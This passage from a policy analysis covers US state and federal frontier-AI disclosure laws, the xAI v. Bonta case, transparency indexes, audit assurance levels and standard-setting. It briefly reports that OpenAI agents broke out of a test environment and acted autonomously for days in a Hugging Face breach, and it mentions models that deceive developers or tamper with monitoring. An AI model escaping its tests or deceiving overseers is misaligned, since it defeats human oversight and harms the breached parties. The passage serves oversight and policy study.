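xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so the law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what data to collect. California replies that the company hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a fair question about a law whose list of topics is open-ended. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out the opposing concern, that a few large companies control what the public can learn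 about these systems. The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about products.

A broad ruling could affect more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois could also be at risk. A ruling for xAI on property or vagueness grounds would probably threaten those laws less. Lawyers and advocates told Transformer they expected California to win, but they support the state's side.

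Whether a disclosure rule is lawful may depend on who receives the information. Bernal distinguished between making a company speak directly to the public and making it report to the government. He started from the view that direct disclosure usually faces strict scrutiny unless it is commercial speech. A duty to report to an agency might therefore be easier to defend, but that isn't settled. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade group, has asked the Supreme Court to review an Oregon law on drug prices, including how strictly courts should examine requirements to report to the government. xAI (2026) filed a brief in that case arguing that compelled speech typically calls for strict scrutiny. Scherer (2026) reported in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* that in June the Court asked the federal government for its view.

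A climate case suggests that the type of information also matters. Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California climate-disclosure laws (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). Companies still have to publish emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but the court found that the state probably can't make them publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished factual records of past emissions from predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject. The ruling was preliminary, like the one against xAI.

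A developer could try to use the climate ruling's reasoning against the state frontier laws, because a summary of catastrophic risk is partly a prediction. The comparison isn't exact, since an AI risk summary concerns the developer's own product and uses a framework the developer wrote. The court objected that the climate law made companies express judgements within a framework set by the state. Still, the ruling is a reason for standards to require facts about past events where they can, such as the number of attempts, the version tested and the results in a red-team report.

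### When the regulator's files leak

Sharing information with officials alone protects it only if they can keep it safe. California's public-records exemption covers incident reports, internal-use assessments and certain whistleblower reports. It doesn't cover the unredacted text of a framework or transparency report, so lawmakers would probably want to add that text if the state started collecting it.

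The exemption also doesn't determine whether an incident report stays confidential after California passes it to the federal government, whose agencies answer records requests under a different law. State officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report on, but they can still send it.

Theft is harder to prevent than accidental release. A regulator that holds files from every frontier developer may attract spies who would otherwise have to break into each company separately. If four regulators held the same file and each had a hypothetical 2% chance of a serious breach a year, the chance of at least one breach over five years would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Real breaches wouldn't be independent, as this calculation assumes, but every extra copy adds to the risk.

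California's law tells the Office of Emergency Services to protect internal-use reports from unauthorised access and to limit access to staff with a specific need for them. It has no equally specific rule for incident reports, which may be just as sensitive. A standard should apply the same protection to both. It should also let officials inspect the most dangerous material at the developer's offices, and set a date for deleting what they no longer need. If someone steals the files, the regulator should have to tell the affected developers quickly, perhaps within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois give developers to report their own incidents. The developers could then change any filters described in the stolen files.

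California must also publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year from January 2027. With so few frontier developers, leaving out names won't conceal much, so officials may need to delay some details.

### Where particular items should go

The table applies these arguments to some items in a disclosure standard. Several placements are debatable, especially the list of domains, which xAI would probably call a trade secret.

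| Item | Proper recipients | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of scraped domains | The public gets the names; the regulator also gets the amounts | Site owners can act only if they see their own names, while the amounts could show rivals which sources to copy |
| Subjects filtered from training data | The public; experts can also inspect the filter's rules | Outsiders can test the claim on the finished model, but the exact rules might reveal what the filter misses |
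| Computing used for training | The public gets the order of magnitude; the regulator gets the exact figure | Outsiders already publish estimates, and officials need precision to check other figures |
| Code that sets the rewards | Nobody routinely; investigators can read it at the developer's offices | A rival could copy it, and officials would rarely need it |
| Red-team success rate, with the attempts and scoring rule | The public | Readers learn how well the safeguards held, without learning how to get past them |
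| Working attack | A government institute or vetted testers | They need it to check the fix, and almost anyone else could misuse it |
| Weakness that remains after a fix | Companies building on the model and the regulator at once; the public in general terms | The companies can add their own safeguards without seeing the attack |
| Share of AI-made changes to training code that people review | The public gets the percentage; the regulator also gets the reviewing methods | The percentage wouldn't help a rival train a model, but it can mislead without the methods |
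| First notice of stolen weights | The regulator and police at once; other developers learn the thief's route; the public learns later | Early publication could warn the thief, but other developers may have the same weakness |
| Near miss that exposed a hospital's password | The hospital and the regulator the same day; the public later, without the hospital's name | The hospital can change the password, and officials can check whether other tests have the same fault |
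| Transcript of a user's conversation | The regulator or vetted experts, with names removed; the user on request | Investigators need to see what the model did, but seldom need to know whom it was talking to |

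## How can anyone check that a disclosure is true?

Two indexes grade AI developers on what they disclose and how they manage risk. Both rely mainly on documents and answers from the companies themselves.

### What the indexes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its five largest sources of a given kind of training data. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. No company adequately disclosed how much its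 training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

Part of the fall in the averages may come from stricter scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several others stricter, so the averages for 2024 and 2025 measure somewhat different things. But other signs of decline don't depend on the scoring. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

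The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. The institute collected public documents and survey answers from nine companies, organised them under 37 indicators, and gave them to seven outside experts. Each expert graded every company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Previous grade, December 2025 | Grade for sharing information |
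| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D- |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | D- |

The three leading companies got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. A company can evidently be fairly open about plans that experts consider inadequate.

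Neither team could inspect a company's servers or test logs, so a developer that published a false figure for the computing power used in training could get credit for disclosing it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad set of tests, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of one of those tests within weeks. The company had detected irregular activity in May, but the experts had no way of knowing that.

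### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical, and says which safeguards each level requires. In February 2026 the company released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* notes that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

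A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group said the framework required safeguards against a High model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have added them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

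An outsider couldn't settle this from the published documents. Even if everyone had agreed on what the framework meant, the answer would have depended on how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI had run the tests.

The breach of Hugging Face revived the dispute. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), several experts argue that the models involved may have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't say whether they had, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The Midas Project's founder acknowledged that the definition of Critical is debatable, because it refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the breach may not have been severe enough. But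 OpenAI would find it harder to repeat its defence from February, since these models reportedly worked on their own for days.

Neither allegation establishes a violation. They do suggest that a framework needs measurable thresholds before anyone can enforce it.

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. This will help readers notice when a promise has been weakened, but developers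 can still weaken it.

### Fines, whistleblowers and demands for records

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU can fine up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for the same company.

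The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of paying $1 million for a false statement, the expected cost would be only $100,000. A lawsuit could hurt it in other ways, such as by frightening customers, and many false statements could bring several fines. Still, state penalties are unlikely to deter a large company unless somebody checks its disclosures.

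Employees are often the first to know that a statement is false. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), large developers in California must tell employees about their whistleblower rights, provide an anonymous way to report problems, and update the person who made the report. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that whistleblowers can sue and recover legal fees if the company violates their rights. Illinois will require monthly updates on the company's internal investigation.

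This protection has gaps. Illinois's law, like California's, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a red-teamer who knows that a test lasted two days instead of 20, but might not include a data-centre technician who notices that a huge training run is missing from the company's reports. Employees may also keep quiet because of non-disparagement agreements, which restrict what they can say about the company. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing one.

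Regulators can also demand information, as the European Commission has begun to do. They should ask for records made during the work itself, because a company can write a new explanation to suit the question. If a company reports 900 red-team attempts in a system card, the AI Office could request the log, count the entries, and check the dates and which version of the model the testers attacked. This works only if the office has people who can read such logs and notice when something is missing. An auditor with access to the company's systems and staff could do the same work more thoroughly.

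### What a frontier AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check that uses non-public information to assess a developer's safety and security claims, and to assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which could benefit if audits became common, but the paper openly describes what each kind of audit would miss.

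Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond testing a single model before release and look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers decide whether to release a model, because a company can have one safe model and still be dangerous. An auditor might examine the main chatbot and never see an internal model with access to the training code. The company might relax a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might behave differently once a customer connects it to other software. Strong protection for the public product also helps little if the weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

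They define four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs below are their loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it could detect | What it could miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of a model, filters on or off, and some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
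| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing, and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampered monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
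| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, records that show any tampering, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says it has trained no large models except those it has reported. At AAL-1, the auditor would have little more than the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor could check a sample of records showing how the company used its chips, but the sample might miss the records that would reveal an unreported model.

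At AAL-3, the auditor could account for all of the company's computing. A company with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If the projects it has disclosed used 7.5 million, then 1.5 million are unexplained. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so the unexplained time would be enough for about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold at which the EU's fullest duties apply. The chips may have been idle, but the auditor would know to ask for evidence. At AAL-4, the auditor would also examine the hardware itself to check that nobody had altered the records.

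Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though they called both dates uncertain. AAL-4 is meant for very high stakes, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

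The paper suggests two ways to prevent leaks: auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and only part of the team sees the most sensitive material. It also proposes secure computing environments where the company can't watch the tests, so that it can't train its next model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

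Audit findings can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically if those conditions change materially.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

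The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of anything it published with redactions. But it can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

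In the report, the auditor must:

- say whether the developer substantially complied with the law
- describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- name the people who carried out the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
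- explain the methods and the kinds of information reviewed.

The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a high-level summary. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a compliant document can be fined, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

An audit report's section on methods may be its most useful part, because the law seems to leave the depth of an audit largely open. One auditor might spend three weeks reading policies and interviewing managers, while another might spend four months repeating the company's tests. Both could conclude that the developer had substantially complied, but the second conclusion would be much better supported. Levi and colleagues note that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those are still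 very new for frontier AI. If Illinois required auditors to state an assurance level, readers could tell the two reports apart at a glance.

### The White House commitment

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball, they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems, and to have outsiders assess these controls. An independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on how the controls are working. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

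Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess safety controls it helped to design, or agree to leave the riskiest systems out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. A company could keep this promise with a much weaker audit than Illinois will require.

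The commitment applies sooner than the Illinois duty. A company that signed it could commission a trial audit in 2027 and publish the results, which would show regulators, before the duty begins, what auditors can realistically do.

### Are there enough auditors, and who should choose them?

Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to greatly shrink the pool of candidate auditors in the short term. Financial auditors may know little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. Many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them.

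The shortage of auditors is serious, but only a handful of companies need these audits. If six developers each needed 15 people for six months each year, the audits would take 45 person-years annually. That seems achievable if accounting and cybersecurity firms supply some of the staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists, such as virologists, for particular parts. People who recently left a developer could work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. Continuous audits at AAL-3 would need far more people.

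Having so few clients also makes it harder for an auditor to show that it is independent. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited all six developers for equal fees and had no other clients would get nearly 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients to stay under either limit, so established firms with varied business have an advantage.

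The developer's power to choose its auditor is a bigger problem. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that this arrangement has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They suggest standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for an easy audit, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. At AAL-3, they propose that someone other than the developer pay. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its law. A legislature could fund audits this way and let the state agency assign the auditor.

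Illinois's signature requirement may help a little. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

If a developer promises only "appropriate" testing in its framework, a compliance audit can become a check of paperwork. Suppose the auditor finds a memo recording that two experts tested the model for a day and a manager considered this appropriate. The auditor can truthfully say that the developer kept its promise, but a customer who reads only the published summary might think the auditor found the model safe.

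Even this limited check lets an auditor find out whether the experts existed, whether they tested the version that customers use, and whether the company left out a bad result. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have read the internal discussions of what the framework meant and repeated the autonomy tests. The public would then have had an opinion from someone other than OpenAI and its critics.

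The auditor could also judge separately whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and compare companies with the best practice in the industry. The Illinois audit mainly covers whether the developer followed its framework, since the auditor assesses compliance and the controls behind it. To judge whether the framework was good enough, auditors would need a standard that the developer hadn't written.

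## Why is it hard to agree on one standard?

Illinois's auditors will need a common standard, and several bodies are working on parts of one. So far they have produced management rules, voluntary questionnaires and advice on testing, but no complete description of what a frontier developer should disclose.

### How experts and governments make a technical standard

International standards for AI come mainly from ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies such as BSI in Britain. A member proposes a project to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. If enough other members support it, a working group of experts writes a draft, and the members comment on it and then vote. Many of the experts work for companies that will have to use the standard.

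A draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a draft that the other 22 want. The process often takes about three years.

ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known AI standard, came out in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for it and how staff assess risks, and a company can be certified against it. The standard applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, so it is little help to an auditor judging whether 300 red-team attempts were enough.

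The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write AI standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. But the Commission's first request, in 2023, was for standards on high-risk uses such as hiring software, and the two bodies missed the original April 2025 deadline. Frontier developers instead have the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in less than a year.

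### Who is working on frontier AI

The US centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. These agreements are voluntary, as was the testing framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2026. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the government was also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models.

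Britain's AI Security Institute set out its own plan on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), after the prime minister promised to work towards standards for secure and suitably transparent development. The institute said that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. It wants to develop new practices and controls with companies and other governments rather than impose requirements, and thinks the results might later feed into formal standards.

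The attention to development is welcome, since the state transparency reports arrive only at release. But the institute depends on the companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to make them share models, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute wouldn't get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had already declined once that month. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the absence of legal powers over model access and mandatory incident reporting.

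Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes technical reports on topics such as safety testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Its advice is not binding, but it can become the "best practice" that a law or an auditor refers to.

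The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. It opened the questionnaire in February 2025 and published the first answers, from about 20 organisations, that April. Developers describe in their own words how they find risks, protect their systems and report on their models. This makes the answers hard to compare, and developers face no penalty for vague ones.

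### A copyright office and a biosecurity agency want different reports

Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis proposed the CLEAR Act in February 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), it would require developers to send the Register of Copyrights a summary of all copyrighted works used to build a generative model before releasing it. Most web pages are under copyright, so a full list could run to billions of items. A biosecurity agency still couldn't learn from it whether the developer had filtered out papers on dangerous viruses.

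Consumer groups have other concerns. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which dealt mainly with catastrophic risk. The advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in Gizmodo, called it a "disastrous proposal" and objected that it did nothing about fraud, discrimination, deepfakes or harm to young people's mental health.

Separate forms could serve these purposes, so different aims needn't prevent agreement. Agreement becomes harder when one law blocks others. Public Citizen objected partly because the draft would take away states' power to deal with the harms it left out.

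### Three years is a long time in AI

New York's abandoned clause on distilled models might soon have gone out of date because, as CSIS notes, developers could find a way other than distillation to make a small model very capable. DeepSeek's R1, the distilled model that probably prompted the clause, came out in January 2025. An ISO project that began then and took the usual three years would finish in January 2028.

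Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work. In a statement that Capitol Releases republished, he calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. But verifiers also need to know what to check, and if each chooses its own tests, developers can choose the verifier with the easiest tests.

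Some questions go out of date much more slowly than others. A particular virology test may be useless in a year, but it will still be worth asking how long the testers had and which version of the model they tested. A law could include questions like these and leave the choice of tests to guidance that officials revise more often.

### Which models should the rules cover?

Suppose a company distils a new model from a larger frontier model, using 2 × 10^25 operations and $20 million of computing. The company has spent $150 million on computing for all its models over the past year and has annual revenue of $40 million. The new model turns out to be very good at finding software flaws.

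| Rule | Is the model or its developer covered? | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, fullest duties | Yes | More than 10^25 operations |
| California's SB 53 | No | Fewer than 10^26 operations |
| New York's original bill | Yes | Distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million |
| Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668 | Yes | More than $5 million on this model and $100 million on all models in a year |
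| June draft of the Great American AI Act | No | Revenue of less than $50 million |

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the revenue test in the June draft. The state laws use revenue only to decide which developers have extra duties, whereas the draft would have exempted companies with lower revenue altogether. That would spare start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory may have almost no sales when it trains its first powerful model.

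The same two representatives replaced the draft in July with the FRONTIER Act, which tied coverage to spending on AI research and development. Spending is a better measure because it's hard to build a frontier model cheaply from scratch. However, a company can build one cheaply by distilling another company's model. R1 reportedly cost $6 million, though CSIS says the total, including earlier experiments, seems to have been much higher.

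Officials could instead add models to the list one at a time, as the EU's AI Office can. Under an early version of SB 53, California's attorney general would have had to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk. The rules would have applied to those developers only after the legislature passed another law. Adding models directly is faster, but officials first have to learn that a small developer's model is dangerous, and that developer doesn't yet have to report to them.

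### The same rule costs some developers much more

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 6% to 12% for one that earns $5 million. Supporters of the July bill emphasized the burden on smaller companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one said that tying coverage to large investments would let smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape. This argument is sound for audits but much weaker for a half-page notice that somebody has stolen a model.

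For developers that publish their weights, the burden of a rule depends on what it requires. They could report the misuse they know about with almost no effort, but they couldn't monitor all misuse, because the model runs on other people's computers, where they can't search users' conversations. Reports on testing before release matter more for them than for anyone else, since they can't withdraw the model if the tests missed something. The Commons committee lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the ten gaps it identifies.

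Competition from Chinese developers is a common reason for American companies to resist rules. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A US rule that delayed American models by several months could therefore eliminate most of their lead.

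Disclosure alone shouldn't cause anything like that delay. Writing up a completed red-team exercise takes days. Chinese developers also have to follow EU rules if they offer their models in the EU, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments. But an American state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or customers in the country. There is also no obvious place to settle common rules with China. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the international network of testing bodies, and China isn't one of them.

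### Companies help to write the rules they will follow

Officials can't write a good rule on training or red teaming without asking people who do the work, most of whom are at a few companies. CSIS found that largely the same firms, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, advised on all the frameworks it compared.

Disagreement over outside evaluation has affected what the rules require. California's legislators added mandatory third-party evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators removed a similar duty after fierce opposition. In Europe, companies objected that the duty went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped to write the Code, said developers shouldn't "grade their own homework". The duty stayed in the Code, with exceptions.

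In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The draft would also override some state laws.

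Much could depend on the word "imminent". Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody knows of a group that plans to try. The developer's lawyers could say that the risk is serious but not imminent. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Anthropic replied to *Politico* that the proposals were "sensible policies" it had promoted openly since June.

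Anthropic was proposing both outside evaluation that no federal law requires and a limit on the government's power over Anthropic's own products. Legislators who receive such a draft should read the triggers and definitions at least as closely as the list of duties.

### What companies and critics want

Few large developers now oppose every mandatory rule. Anthropic has its own draft of such rules, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff welcomes the biggest companies' support for regulation and likes the idea of independent monitors inside them. The companies also have reasons besides safety to want regulation. For example, a law that makes competitors publish the same facts removes the disadvantage of disclosing first.

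Some trade groups object to what the rules require. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, whose members are technology companies, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that compulsory audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. Other groups mainly want a single federal rule. Fifty different incident forms would be a nuisance for a developer with customers in every state, though the three frontier laws passed so far are nearly identical.

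The White House has preferred agreements to laws. The vice president praised this approach when the administration announced its September accord with developers, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The White House has since become more demanding, and its task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

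Critics of transparency laws say a company can publish everything asked of it and still release a dangerous model. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government to go beyond disclosure by setting the safety rules and requiring independent audits. An official enforcing a binding limit on dangerous abilities would still need honest test results, so these groups and the supporters of disclosure can agree on most of what a report should contain.

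### Should a federal rule replace the state ones?

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and set out possible limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" AI laws.

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

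The FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption in July. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, says that federal law would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while states would generally have kept their authority over how people use AI. But preemption no longer had an end date. ARI also objected that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the federal market of private auditors would take years to set up. In the meantime, developers might have had no working audit rule.

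A federal rule could also be better than the state ones in some ways. FPF points out that the June draft didn't require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident. Developers might therefore have had to report the theft of a model before anyone was hurt, as they would have under New York's original bill. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which the state laws include. If federal law had completely replaced state law, officials would have gained early reports of theft but lost reports of deception. They would get both under a federal minimum that states can add to.

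The state laws already offer a way to avoid duplicate work. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that officials in all three states can designate a substantially equivalent federal standard, which a developer can then follow instead. California's clause concerns incident reports and covers federal guidance as well as federal laws. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

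This seems better than preemption, because the federal rule has to be good enough before it replaces anything. But each state decides what is equivalent, so the three could disagree. The clauses also don't cover foreign rules, so a developer that has sent the EU's AI Office a thorough account of an incident must still file separately in the states.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

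By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act had dropped July's approach, and Obernolte hadn't formally joined it.

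| Proposal | What developers would disclose | Who would test the models | Control over release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
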